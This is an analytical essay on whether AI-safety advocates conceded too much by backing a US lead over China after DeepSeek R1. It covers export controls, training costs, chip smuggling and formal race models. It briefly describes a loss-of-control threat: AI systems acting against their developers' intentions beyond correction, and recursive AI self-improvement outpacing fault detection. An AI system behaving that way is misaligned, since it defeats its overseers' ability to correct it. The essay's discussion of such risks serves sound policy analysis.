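# Safety advocates' case for beating China in AI after DeepSeek

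## The DeepSeek release and what safety advocates had said about China before it

In January 2025 the Chinese AI company DeepSeek released R1, a model that came close to the best American systems at mathematics and programming and that anyone could download for free. Many American politicians and investors concluded that the United States had a smaller lead in AI than they had assumed and had to move faster.

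That conclusion was awkward for people who had spent years warning about catastrophic risk, the risk that advanced AI causes mass harm. The harm might come through misuse, such as a terrorist group using a model to design a pathogen, or through loss of control, where AI systems act against their developers' intentions in ways people cannot correct. Several well-known people in this camp responded to DeepSeek by arguing that the United States should indeed stay ahead of China, that it should tighten its restrictions on chip sales to do so, and that safety and security work would help it compete. Their critics, some of whom worry about the same risks, think this conceded too much. In their view, the advocates had accepted the race frame (the idea that AI development is chiefly a contest between the United States and China which one of them must win), and the race frame is the usual argument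 against caution.

Many safety advocates had favoured an American lead in AI for years before DeepSeek became famous. Their earlier views are part of judging whether they conceded anything in 2025.

### What DeepSeek released

DeepSeek released V3, a general-purpose competitor to OpenAI's GPT-4o, in late December 2024. R1 followed on 20 January 2025, according to *Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* (2025). R1 is a reasoning model, which writes out a long chain of intermediate steps before it answers. DeepSeek built it on V3, largely through reinforcement learning. The model attempted math and coding problems, software checked the final answers, and training strengthened whatever had produced correct ones. R1 is also open-weight, so anyone can download its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and run or modify it, but DeepSeek did not release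 the training data.

*DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) compares R1 with o1, OpenAI's reasoning model. R1 scored 79.8% on the 2024 edition of AIME, a mathematics competition for high-school students, against 79.2% for o1. It was slightly behind on competitive programming, further behind on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions (71.5% to 75.7%), and much further behind on SimpleQA, which tests recall of facts (30.1% to 47.0%). DeepSeek took o1's scores from OpenAI's reports because its staff had trouble getting access to o1 from mainland China, so the models were not tested side by side. It seems fair to describe R1 as close to the frontier, but level with it only in mathematics and competitive programming.

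The most widely repeated figure was V3's training cost of about $5.6 million. DeepSeek-AI (2024) calculated it in the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* by multiplying 2.788 million chip-hours on Nvidia's H800s by an assumed rental price of $2 an hour, which gives $5.576 million. On the 2,048 chips that DeepSeek described, that is about 57 days of continuous running. The figure covers only V3's official training. DeepSeek said it excluded earlier research and trial runs, and it also leaves out salaries and the price of buying the chips. R1's training added 147,000 chip-hours, or $294,000 at the same assumed price, according to a later revision of the R1 paper.

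Heise's *DeepSeek*, which drew on the chip analysts at SemiAnalysis, said the $5.6 million was probably a small part of the company's total costs. The newsletter Interconnects, in *DeepSeek V3 and the actual cost of training frontier AI models*, blamed the misunderstanding mostly on the public reaction, since DeepSeek had stated the caveat openly. People at the time said DeepSeek had spent 3% to 5% of what o1 reportedly cost OpenAI to develop, which compares the cost of one training run with the cost of developing a model.

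Investors reacted to V3's cost a month after it became public. On Monday 27 January, after DeepSeek's free assistant had overtaken ChatGPT in downloads from Apple's app store, Nvidia's shares fell just under 17%. Its market value dropped by $593 billion, a one-day record for any company, according to the Hawaii Tribune-Herald (*DeepSeek sparks AI stock selloff; Nvidia posts record market-cap loss*). Broadcom fell by more than 19% and the chipmaker TSMC by more than 15% (Nusca, 2025, *DeepSeek*). Investors feared that if good models needed so little computing power, American companies had been buying too many chips. Nusca's newsletter also carried the counterargument that cheaper AI might increase use enough to raise total demand for chips. Share prices recovered part of the loss within the week.

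### The chip controls up to January 2025

The H800 existed only because of American export controls, which restrict sales of advanced AI chips and chipmaking equipment to China. The Commerce Department announced the first broad round on 7 October 2022. *A Seismic Shift*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, called that round the most expansive export control action in decades.

These rules work through technical thresholds, and Nvidia kept designing chips that fell just under them. The first round covered the A100 and H100, which were Nvidia's best AI chips at the time. Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800, which had a slower link between chips, cut from 600 to 400 gigabytes per second. That link matters because developers split a large training run across thousands of chips that must exchange results constantly. DeepSeek's engineers worked around the slower link, partly by programming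 the hardware at a very low level. In October 2023 officials added thresholds for a chip's total processing performance and performance density, which covered the H800. Nvidia then designed the H20, a cut-down H100 with fewer cores but fast memory, which suits it to inference (running a model after training). The sequence below follows the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025).

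| Round | Nvidia chips newly covered | Other main changes | Chips for China that remained legal |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | A100, H100 | Controls on chipmaking equipment | A800 and H800, designed afterwards |
| October 2023 | A800, H800 | New tests of performance and density | H20, announced the next month |
| December 2024 | None of the above | High-bandwidth memory, more equipment, 140 more Chinese entities on the restricted list | H20 |
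| January 2025 | None of the above | Worldwide licensing to stop China getting compute through third countries; limits on exporting the weights of the most advanced closed American models | H20 |

Nvidia could legally sell the H20 to Chinese customers until the spring of 2025. DeepSeek trained both models on the H800, which Nvidia could sell to Chinese customers for about a year before officials banned those sales. R1 was therefore poor evidence of what a Chinese company could do under the rules in force in January 2025, though many people used it that way.

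### Why people worried about AI risk feared a race

Precautions take time, so if two developers are level, the one that stops to test its system may fall behind a rival that doesn't. The rival's untested system exposes everyone to the risk, including the careful developer.

Some invented numbers show how strong the pull to skip safety testing can be. Suppose that two equally matched developers can each spend six months on testing, which cuts the chance of the first advanced system causing a catastrophe from 10% to 2%. Each developer values coming first safely at 1, a catastrophe at 0, and a safe win by the rival at some L in between. If the rival skips the tests, testing gains nothing, because the careful developer comes second and the world runs the 10% risk anyway. If the rival tests, skipping guarantees first place with a 90% chance of safety, which is worth 0.90. Testing as well gives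 an even chance of first place and a 98% chance of safety, which is worth 0.49 × (1 + L). Skipping is therefore the better choice whenever L is below about 0.84. Both developers then skip, and they end up worse off than if both had tested.

How much danger a developer will accept depends heavily on L, how bad it would be to lose. If it thinks a rival's safe success would be nearly as good as its own, it has little reason to gamble, as long as the rival is careful too. But it will accept a good deal of extra danger to prevent a rival's success that it thinks would be a disaster. So arguments about how terrible a Chinese victory would be bear directly on safety, even when the people making them never mention testing. Such a victory may really be that bad, in which case some of the extra danger may be worth accepting.

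The developers can get out of the trap in two ways. They can agree to test and find a way to check on each other, or one of them can get far enough ahead to spend the six months testing and still come first. In 2017 Dario Amodei, then a researcher at OpenAI and now the chief executive of Anthropic, warned that a race between the United States and China could create "the perfect storm for safety catastrophes to happen". The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control*, a long attack on the chip controls, quotes the warning as evidence of how far he later moved. But a person can fear a close race and also support a large lead, at least in theory, and a good number of people who worried about catastrophic risk came to do both.

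### The argument for a lead before DeepSeek

The practical means of control was compute, the computing power (mostly advanced chips) that developers need to train and run AI models. A government can count advanced chips and block their sale more easily than it can stop ideas and software from spreading, because the chips are physical goods that very few companies can make. The Cairo Review traces this idea to researchers working on AI alignment (getting AI systems to pursue the goals their developers intend) and to a 2018 report on malicious uses of AI by Miles Brundage, Shahar Avin and Jack Clark. According to the Review, a general concern about misuse narrowed to a concern about China in 2021 and 2022.

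The people involved overlapped too. *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, an article in Transformer, draws on WIRED's reporting to trace key work on the October 2022 controls to a few officials with ties to the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank at Georgetown University, and to the White House science office. One was Jason Matheny, who had studied existential risk, the risk of human extinction or something comparably final, at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. He later became head of RAND, a large policy research organisation. Two others were Tarun Chhabra and Ben Buchanan, who both took technology posts in the White House. Open Philanthropy, a foundation focused on global catastrophic risks, funded both CSET and RAND. The article discloses that Open Philanthropy is also Transformer's main funder, which makes the account harder to dismiss as hostile.

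These careers and grants show that people who cared about catastrophic risk were close to the decision, but they do not establish that fear of losing control of AI moved the government to act. The Congressional Research Service says the official reasons were Chinese military use of the technology and China's drive for a self-sufficient chip industry. A national commission chaired by Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, had already asked for tighter controls on chipmaking equipment in 2021, and Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, publicly argued for treating advanced computing as a security matter.

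People close to this work still disagree about whether it was hawkish. Some remember the early CSET as a calming influence. They say its researchers showed that Washington was overrating Chinese progress, and did so partly because they thought false fears would feed an arms race. They see the chip controls as more ambiguous, since these held China back without pushing American AI forward. Others think this is too generous and that the controls were a plain attempt to beat China at building AI. Both accounts have some support. In March 2021 Saif Khan of CSET urged the Senate to adopt chip controls so that democracies would lead in advanced chips. In the same testimony he asked for collaboration with competitors, including China, to avoid "races to the bottom".

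By 2024 much of that ambiguity had gone. In June, Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published "Situational Awareness", a long essay that was widely read in AI policy. He argued that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can, would be a decisive strategic technology. He warned that the Chinese Communist Party would come to see this, and that the free world might not survive losing the race. To stay ahead, he wanted the United States to put a trillion dollars into computing and energy. Transformer points out that he soon started a hedge fund that invests in chips, energy and data centres, which critics cite when they claim that industry promoted the idea of a race for its own gain. Later in 2024 Amodei proposed what he called an entente strategy, in which a coalition of democracies would gain a decisive AI advantage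 and then offer other countries the benefits of AI on certain conditions.

On 6 January 2025, Amodei took the case to the incoming administration in a Wall Street Journal article, *Trump Can Keep America's AI Advantage*, written with Matt Pottinger, deputy national security adviser in Trump's first term. Amodei and Pottinger (2025) predicted that by 2027 AI would probably be smarter than Nobel Prize winners across most fields of science and engineering, and able to finish tasks that take people months or years, including designing new weapons. They told Trump that he had a chance to establish a historic advantage for "the U.S. and the free world", and the article's subheading called for strong export controls. DeepSeek had released V3 by then, but R1 was still two weeks away. Amodei's 29 January essay defending the controls restated the position he had put to Trump before R1 came out.

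### The lesson Washington drew from R1

Trump called DeepSeek's rise "a wake-up call for our industries", Fortune (2025) reported. Others called it a "Sputnik moment", after the Soviet satellite that shocked the United States in 1957, according to Froman (2025) in *DeepSeek*. David Sacks, the venture capitalist whom Trump had put in charge of AI and cryptocurrency policy, said R1 showed that Trump "was right to rescind the Biden EO", Quartz reported. Biden's 2023 executive order had, among other things, required developers of the most powerful models to share safety test results with the government. Sacks complained that the order had held American companies back and that nobody had checked whether China would accept similar limits.

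The remark is a weak argument about that order. Trump revoked it on 20 January, the day DeepSeek released R1, so he was not responding to R1. OpenAI had released o1, the model DeepSeek was trying to match with R1, while the order was in force. Fortune also objected that China had recently adopted rules of its own.

The reasoning behind the remark is harder to answer. Sacks told Fox News, in *China is 'hot on our heels' in AI race*, that the American lead was three to six months and that Chinese companies were catching up very fast. A lead of that size would not safely cover the six months of testing in the invented example above. The advocates wanted to widen this narrow lead by denying China chips, while Sacks wanted to remove any domestic rule that might slow American companies down. A person who accepts that the United States must win can easily move from the first view to the second.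 Eighteen months later, in July 2026, the Chinese model Kimi K3 beat leading American systems on several benchmarks. Sacks then warned that the United States was in danger of losing the race and argued again for a hands-off approach to regulation, as Axios reported in *Kimi K3's performance bolsters Sacks' case against AI regulation* (2026).

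## The argument that chip controls matter more after DeepSeek

DeepSeek's success at first seemed to weaken the case for holding China back by denying it chips. If good models were becoming so cheap to train, a shortage of chips might not matter much.

On 29 January 2025, nine days after R1 came out, Amodei argued in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* that DeepSeek's models made the controls "even more existentially important than they were a week ago". His argument starts with the economics of training and turns to China later.

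### Why cheaper models would not mean fewer chips

Amodei starts from the scaling laws, which he and his future co-founders at Anthropic were among the first to document while working at OpenAI. Models trained with more compute do better across a wide range of tasks, and the improvement is smooth enough to plan around. In his hypothetical example, a model that costs $1 million to train might solve 20% of important coding tasks, a $10 million model 40%, and a $100 million model 60%.

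Researchers also keep finding ways to get the same result with less compute. A trick that doubles efficiency would cut the cost of the 40% model from $10 million to $5 million. Amodei says companies respond to such savings by spending more, although many people assume they would buy fewer chips. His reason is that a smarter model is worth so much more to them than a cheaper copy of the old one. By his figures, a company with $10 million that finds a tenfold saving spends the full $10 million on the 60% model instead of retraining its 40% model for $1 million.

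If that is right, DeepSeek's efficiency tricks made every chip more valuable. DeepSeek had published them, so American companies could use them too, and they had more chips to use them on. Spending since then fits this premise. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, reports in *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) that the world's AI computing power had grown to the equivalent of about 20 million Nvidia H100 chips by May 2026. It puts the annual investment behind this growth in the hundreds of billions of dollars.

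Amodei attributed R1's ability to match o1 at mathematics to timing. Companies had only begun in 2024 to focus on training reasoning models with reinforcement learning, and they were still spending little on it. Raising that spending from $100,000 to $1 million was enough to produce huge gains, so any company with a strong base model could achieve them. R1's extra training cost about $294,000, which falls within that range. Amodei considered V3 the real innovation and R1 much less interesting as engineering.

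He expected this window to close quickly, once companies were spending hundreds of millions or billions of dollars on the new stage. So far that forecast looks doubtful. Anthropic's *2028* (May 2026), a policy paper on competition with China, still described the American lead as "at least several months". Anthropic blames the narrow lead on smuggled chips, foreign data centres and the copying of American models. This may be correct, but it makes his forecast hard to test, because a narrow lead can always be attributed to loopholes.

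### The arithmetic of DeepSeek's costs

Amodei guesses that the cost of training a model of a given quality falls about fourfold a year. He also judges V3 to be about a factor of two behind the leading American models on the scaling curve, so a model of V3's quality should have needed only about half their training budget even without that decline. Together, these estimates imply that, on the ordinary trend, a developer at the end of 2024 should have been able to train something like V3 for about an eighth of what the American models had cost a year earlier.

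DeepSeek reported a cost of $5.6 million for V3, so it beat the trend only if those American models cost more than about $45 million. Amodei said only that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the Anthropic model he uses for comparison, cost "a few $10M's". At $20 million, Sonnet would have cost 3.6 times as much as V3, and at $30 million, 5.4 times as much. Both are less than the eightfold difference that the trend predicts, which is why he calls DeepSeek "on-trend at best".

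The calculation slightly overstates his case. By his own dates, Sonnet was 7 to 10 months older than V3, not a full year. If costs fall fourfold a year, they fall by a factor of 2.2 to 3.2 in that time. Doubling this to allow for V3 being the weaker model gives an expected saving of 4.5 to 6.3 times. DeepSeek is then on trend if Sonnet cost $30 million, and somewhat ahead if it cost $40 million. Either way, the saving is far smaller than in the popular story that DeepSeek did for $6 million what cost American companies billions.

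RAND's *DeepSeek's Lesson* (2025), by Ashley Lin and Lennart Heim, supports Amodei's guess of a fourfold yearly gain. It reports that better algorithms halve the compute needed for a given result about every eight months, and that better hardware doubles performance for the same money every two years. Those rates equal yearly gains of about 2.8 times and 1.4 times, or about four times combined. The other inputs come largely from Amodei, who runs a company that competes with DeepSeek, and outsiders could not check what Sonnet cost or how it did on Anthropic's internal tests.

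The fact that DeepSeek's costs were on trend is also only partly reassuring. Amodei concedes that before DeepSeek, no Chinese company had been the first to demonstrate the expected fall in costs, and he calls this change geopolitically significant. He uses his arithmetic to answer people who thought chips had stopped mattering, but it doesn't show that the American lead was large.

### What DeepSeek's own chips showed

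DeepSeek seems to have owned far more chips than the 2,048 it described using for V3. Amodei relies on a SemiAnalysis report that DeepSeek had about 50,000 Nvidia Hopper chips, a mix of H100s, H800s and H20s. He values them at around $1 billion and guesses that the major American AI companies had at most two or three times as many. In a footnote, he corrects his earlier claim in some interviews that all 50,000 were H100s. He admits that nobody can be certain the report is true and notes Nvidia's statement that DeepSeek had complied fully with the controls.

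He sees DeepSeek's mixture of chips as evidence that loopholes were being closed. The H800s probably reached DeepSeek before officials banned them. The H20s were still legal, and he wanted them banned too. Any H100s must have come from smugglers. If the controls had done nothing, he argues, DeepSeek would probably have had a full fleet of H100s.

Amodei says DeepSeek did so well because its resources were not much smaller than those of its American rivals. This defends the controls against the charge of failure only by conceding that they had barely begun to take effect. Lin and Heim cite contrary evidence from DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, who had called the embargo on high-end chips his company's main constraint. Both accounts could be true, since a company may have enough chips to train one good model but too few for the experiments that would lead to the next. Still, the case for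 the controls in January 2025 was mostly a forecast, and DeepSeek's record up to then couldn't show whether it was right.

Amodei forecast that AI "smarter than almost all humans at almost all things" would require millions of chips and at least tens of billions of dollars, and would most likely arrive in 2026 or 2027. He was sure that several American companies would have the chips. He thought China would have them only if the controls leaked on an enormous scale, and he doubted that smugglers could manage it. He wrote that people can hide $1 billion of trade but would struggle to hide $10 billion, and that a million chips might be physically hard to move.

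### A world with one AI power or two

Amodei thought the chip supply would determine which of two "starkly different" worlds we get. In a bipolar world, both the United States and China have AI at this level, and science and technology advance extremely fast in both. He doubted that they would stay balanced. China could probably direct more talent, money and attention to military uses, and with its huge industrial base, it might take a commanding lead even if its models were no better. In a unipolar world, only the United States and its allies have such AI, at least for a while. They might turn a temporary lead into a lasting one, because AI systems can eventually help to build smarter AI systems. He thought only well-enforced export controls could keep millions of chips out of China, which made them the most important influence on the outcome.

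The argument rests on military power. Amodei says in a footnote that he doesn't want to deny China the medical, scientific or economic benefits of AI, only military dominance. Willison (2025), in a blog post with the same title as Amodei's essay, *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, also took Amodei's concern to be military. He noted that Amodei never mentions that DeepSeek releases its model weights for free.

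Amodei never mentions loss of control either, or safety testing, although Anthropic describes its mission as a safe transition to advanced AI. The omission matters because he expects a lead to become permanent through AI systems that build better AI systems. Many people worried about loss of control fear this process most, since developers would have little time to notice and correct a fault. Amodei presents it only as an opportunity for whichever side is ahead. He may have been writing for readers who cared about China and not much about AI safety, but he gave them no reason to think that an American company might ever need to slow down.

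Amodei also assumes that only the side with the chips will have the models, and he doesn't discuss the possibility that they could be stolen. If an American company trained such a model in 2026 and Chinese spies copied its weights, China would have the same model without the chips it took to train it, and the unipolar world might end within weeks.

Chip controls would still limit what a thief could do with a stolen model. A thief with a tenth of the chips could run only about a tenth as many copies and would have a tenth of the capacity for the experiments that lead to the model's successor. That is a serious handicap if the power of such AI comes from running enormous numbers of copies at once, as Amodei's phrase "countries of geniuses in a datacenter" suggests. It matters much less for some dangerous uses, such as searching an enemy's software for flaws, which might need only a modest cluster.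 A unipolar world therefore requires secure weights as well as scarce chips.

### Whether scarcity helped China

On the day Amodei published his essay, Brookings' *DeepSeek shows the limits of US export controls on AI chips* (2025) argued the opposite. It said that engineers with almost unlimited computing power feel little pressure to use it well, while DeepSeek's engineers looked for efficient methods because they knew they couldn't simply add more of the best chips. On this view, the controls may have sped up the progress they were supposed to slow. Once China learns to make leading chips, which Brookings treats as inevitable, it will have both the chips and the efficient methods.

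Lin and Heim replied that American companies also work constantly on efficiency, as their smaller and cheaper models show. Scarcity may encourage clever methods, but it also limits how many experiments a company can run, and most experiments fail. If a shortage of compute were an advantage, they argued, poorly equipped startups would lead the field. They also pointed out that DeepSeek had not yet felt the full effect of the controls, partly because it had bought a cluster of 10,000 A100s before the controls began.

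The point about startups is good, but it doesn't fully answer the claim that pressure produces methods nobody would otherwise have looked for. The size of the effect matters more. If controls leave Chinese companies with a tenth of their rivals' compute, and scarcity drives them to double their efficiency, they are still five times behind. If they publish their methods, as DeepSeek did, American companies can adopt them and the gap returns to tenfold. The controls would backfire in this way only if the methods stayed secret and scarcity raised efficiency by more than the controls cut compute, and nothing in DeepSeek's results suggests an effect that large.

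Brookings has a stronger case about Chinese chipmaking. *Stack battles* (2026), from the Brussels think tank Bruegel, says American controls helped create a captive home market for Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, though it still considers Huawei's chips technologically inferior. Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* links tighter controls to faster Chinese chip production, but only as a correlation. Anthropic answers that Beijing was putting enormous sums into chips years before the controls existed. That is true, but paying for factories doesn't ensure that anyone will buy their chips, and the controls gave Chinese companies a strong reason to buy them.

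Brookings' alternative was to outrun China through domestic investment and an "innovation-friendly" approach to regulation. This is close to what Sacks was saying, and it offers nothing to someone who worries about catastrophic risk. (Google, Meta, Amazon and Microsoft are among Brookings' donors, as it discloses.)

Lin and Heim wanted tighter controls and, above all, faster ones. According to them, the Commerce Department realised within a month of the October 2022 rules that allowing the H800 was a mistake, but took until October 2023 to ban it. If DeepSeek had been limited to H20s, its chips would have had 6.7 times less computing performance than the H100. Reports of a coming ban on high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that sits next to the processor in an AI chip, appeared in July 2024, but officials didn't impose it until December. Chinese companies probably used those months to stockpile.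 TSMC had also produced at least hundreds of thousands of restricted AI chip dies, the processors inside the finished chips, for Huawei. Lin and Heim asked officials to restrict the H20 and to provide more technical experts for the bureau that runs the controls, which was short of money and staff. Their evidence makes a decent case for controls in principle, but also shows that the government had been running them poorly.

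### Huawei's output and China's share of compute

Amodei had predicted that Chinese chips would not compete with American ones any time soon, and independent estimates support this. Epoch AI expects Huawei to make 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, against 5.9 million from Nvidia. Huawei's chips are also much weaker. In H100-equivalents, a unit that counts chips by their computing power, Huawei would make 880,000 and Nvidia 23 million. Huawei's total would be just under 4% of Nvidia's, and even the top of Epoch's range is only 6%. The tightest limit on Huawei's production is high-bandwidth memory. If it had to rely on memory made in China, its output could stay around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028.

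These figures are based on the chips' specifications, and for some work Huawei is closer than they suggest. When a developer runs a finished model, memory speed often matters more than raw computing power. Epoch thinks Huawei's Ascend 950DT may match Nvidia's B300 on memory bandwidth per dollar, assuming a price of about $20,000. But Huawei's software is less mature, so its customers probably get less out of each chip.

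*China's AI Chip Deficit*, McGuire's December 2025 analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations, reached a similar result. He estimated that Huawei's output would be 4% of Nvidia's in 2026 and 2% in 2027. McGuire favours the controls, but he chose assumptions generous to Huawei. For example, he assumed Huawei would make 800,000 AI chips in 2025, twice the highest public estimate and four times the Commerce Department's figure.

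Huawei then did roughly that. Epoch also estimates 800,000 chips for 2025, and the market research firm IDC counted about 812,000 shipped, according to The Decoder's *Chinese chipmakers now control 41 percent of China's AI accelerator market*. So American officials seem to have badly underestimated how many chips Huawei could produce. But much of this output depended on large amounts of TSMC silicon and Korean memory that Huawei had stockpiled and smuggled in, and Epoch expects that stockpile to run out in 2026.

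Anthropic's May 2026 paper uses the same 4% and 2%, which come from assumptions favourable to Huawei, so it isn't exaggerating there. Its claim that America will have "roughly 11 times more compute" than China's AI sector comes from an outside study and describes what would happen if Washington tightened its restrictions, not the position in 2026. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* independently estimates from customs records and production data that about 72% of AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, a ratio of about seven to one.

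Whether China got its "millions of chips" depends on whether one counts chips or computing power. According to IDC, about 4 million AI cards were shipped there in 2025 alone, 2.2 million of them Nvidia's. But many of the chips that Chinese companies could buy were weak. Epoch estimates that the H20s China imported before the spring of 2025 supplied as much computing power as about 220,000 H100s, which at Lin and Heim's ratio means about 1.5 million H20s. Epoch's estimates imply that China's total computing power at the end of 2025 was equivalent to a little under 2 million H100s.

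This falls between the two worlds Amodei described, because China is far from shut out of AI compute but also far from parity. His forecast for American companies came true. Epoch AI found that five of them owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, an average of nearly 3 million H100-equivalents each.

He also expected the gap between the largest clusters to grow, and it probably has. In January 2025 he estimated that DeepSeek's whole fleet was between a third and a half the size of Colossus, the cluster Elon Musk's xAI had built in Memphis. Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia now has the computing power of about 81,000 H100 chips, according to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026). That is 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2, the world's largest AI data centre. The two comparisons involve different Chinese companies, so they are better evidence that the gap has grown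 than of how much it has grown.

### Smuggled and rented chips

Amodei was too optimistic about smuggling. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought about 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, roughly a third of the country's AI compute, with a range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The estimate combines two methods, with more weight on the first. The first adds up chips that allegedly went missing from legal supply chains and scales up the total to account for undetected cases, which gives about 530,000. The second multiplies the number of sellers on China's grey market by how much each seemed to sell, which gives about 700,000. The biggest unknown is the share of smuggling that is detected, and Epoch's central guess is about a quarter.

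Two cases account for nearly nine-tenths of the computing power in the known allegations. In the larger one, federal prosecutors charged a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro and two others with diverting $2.5 billion of servers. The indictment explicitly places only $510 million worth in China, but prosecutors appear to believe that at least half of the chips got there. The smaller case concerns Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company that imported $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware. Bloomberg suggested that Megaspeed's Malaysian data centres held tens of thousands fewer chips than the company had bought. C4ADS (2026), a group that investigates illicit trade, says the company's owners may have ties to China. Courts have not yet tested most of these allegations.

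Trade statistics support the same conclusion. Epoch found that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China.

Epoch's central estimate is that 466,000 actual chips were smuggled, so smugglers probably did not move the million that Amodei thought would be so difficult, though they may have moved almost half that many. Several of the larger cases imply a price of $25,000 to $31,000 a chip, which would make the trade worth about $12 billion to $14 billion, more than he thought anyone could easily hide. Journalists and prosecutors did uncover a good part of it, but mostly after the chips had gone.

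Even perfect border enforcement would have left a large gap, because Chinese companies can rent chips they are barred from buying. American rules cover the sale of a chip and generally don't stop a customer in China from using one in another country over the internet. Brookings listed this as a weakness in January 2025, but Amodei did not mention it. By 2026 it had become important. Anthropic cites a Financial Times report that Alibaba and ByteDance train their flagship models on restricted American chips in Southeast Asian data centres. Anthropic groups this with smuggling as "illicit and evasive compute access", although it acknowledges that the controls don't cover it. Epoch's smuggling estimate excludes rented compute, and so does China's 10% share, which counts chips by location.

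So Amodei was wrong to treat well-enforced controls on sales as enough, because a developer can also train a model on chips it rents. Renting does have one advantage for Washington, since a later government could order the supplier to cut off access, which it can't do once a chip is in Shenzhen.

### The chips behind DeepSeek's later models

DeepSeek itself said in December 2025, in a paper accompanying its V3.2 model, that access to compute was still its biggest constraint, as McGuire notes. When it released a preview of V4 on 24 April 2026, it said it had optimised the model for Huawei's Ascend chips, and Reuters later reported that Ascend chips had done some of the training. Cunningham, in *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims*, points out that this settles little, because Huawei did not specify which stages of training had used its chips. Training includes an expensive first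 stage, in which a model learns from trillions of words or word fragments, and several cheaper stages afterwards. Three weeks after the preview, Anthropic cited American government and media reports that DeepSeek had trained its latest model on banned American chips. The two accounts may both be accurate, if DeepSeek used different chips for different stages.

DeepSeek's plans suggest the same division of labour. It intends to install at least 160,000 Ascend 950DTs in a new data centre in Inner Mongolia, according to a Bloomberg report summarised by TechNode (2026). That is about half of all the 950DTs that Epoch expects Huawei to make in 2026, and they would have about as much computing power as 80,000 H100s. The Next Web's *DeepSeek plans large Huawei chip order for new Inner Mongolia data centre* adds that the site may begin partial operations in late 2027 or early 2028. DeepSeek wants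 the chips to serve its users and currently has no plans to train on them. Amodei's judgement of Chinese chips therefore still seems right for training, but DeepSeek is preparing to depend much less on American hardware for running finished models.

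## The argument that a lead over China buys time for safety

Amodei's essay of 29 January 2025 defended the chip controls on military grounds and never mentioned loss of control. He connected the two subjects a week later in *Anthropic's Dario Amodei on AI Competition* (Schneider, 2025), an interview for the newsletter and podcast ChinaTalk. Schneider reminded him that people worried about AI safety had warned for years against racing, and asked how he had come to support export controls. Amodei replied that the two positions "aren't really opposed".

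### Six months out of two years

Amodei worries about a close race. If the United States and China are level at every stage, he said, both have strong economic and military reasons to keep going, and only very strong evidence of danger would stop them. But if America had a two-year lead, which he called a buffer, it could perhaps spend six months of it making sure its own systems were safe and still be first.

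A country can gain a lead by speeding up or by slowing its rival down. Speeding up partly defeats the purpose, because the faster a company moves, the less time it has to be careful. Amodei liked chip controls because they slow China down, but he expected that America would have to accelerate somewhat as well.

He was tentative about all of this, and told ChinaTalk that the plan "may be futile". His example assumes a two-year lead, the largest he thought feasible, and that Chinese spies fail to steal the leading models during that time. He considered preventing this "quite challenging" but possible, with help from the American government and from AI systems that are good at cybersecurity.

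Opponents of American bills to measure or restrict AI risks had argued that if the United States slowed down, China would jump ahead and win. "That argument is absolutely correct," Amodei said. Taken literally, this is inconsistent with his own plan, because a country that is two years ahead can slow down by six months without being overtaken. He presumably meant that the argument is correct while the lead is small, but he didn't say how small, and a politician who wanted to vote against a safety bill could quote him without that qualification. He had accepted his opponents' premise and proposed to use export controls to make it false later.

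He also said that a truly convincing demonstration that AI systems were an imminent danger to civilisation might change the situation. The existing arguments worried him enough to do research on them, but he thought they were nowhere near strong enough to make two rival superpowers pause. He told people who wanted a pause that producing such evidence should be their "number one task", and he expected to learn a lot over the next 12 to 18 months.

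This standard is demanding, because a system capable of providing the demonstration might already be dangerous. But Washington and Beijing would probably need such a demonstration before they stopped together. A country with a large lead could act on weaker evidence, since it would have to convince only its own government. That may be the best reason for a safety advocate to want such a lead.

### How a lead affects safety in theory

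The idea is much older than DeepSeek. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), a report for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, described a race between several teams to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c* and chooses a level of safety *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Its score is *c* − *s*, so any increase in safety slows the team by an equal amount, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

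A working AI is worth 1 to the team that builds it, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. If a rival builds a working AI, a team gets 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. A team with an enmity of 0 doesn't mind who wins, while a team with an enmity of 1 considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. (In the earlier invented example about testing, *L* was the same thing as 1 − *e*.)

Suppose everyone knows everyone's capability, and the leader is ahead by a margin Δ. If the leader's safety level is *s*, the second team can win only by cutting its own safety to just below *s* − Δ, and winning this way would be worth about *s* − Δ to it. Letting the leader win is worth *s*(1 − *e*), which is the chance that the leader's AI works (*s*) multiplied by the value of a rival's success (1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between teams). The second team has no reason to undercut the leader as long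 as *s* − Δ ≤ *s*(1 − *e*), or equivalently *s* ≤ Δ/*e*. The leader therefore chooses a safety level of Δ/*e*, or complete safety if its margin is larger than the enmity.

With a margin of 0.25 and an enmity of 1, the leader's safety is 0.25, and the chance of disaster is 75%. Doubling the margin cuts that chance to 50%, which is Amodei's buffer in mathematical form. His argument covers only the lead, but halving the enmity would also cut the risk to 50%, with no change in the lead. Export controls may well increase both the lead and the enmity, and a policy that increases them in the same proportion leaves the risk unchanged.

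The number of teams also affects the risk. When capabilities are random numbers between 0 and 1 and enmity is 1, Armstrong and colleagues' formulas give a 67% chance of disaster with two teams and 83% with five, because the average margin between first and second place shrinks as more teams join.

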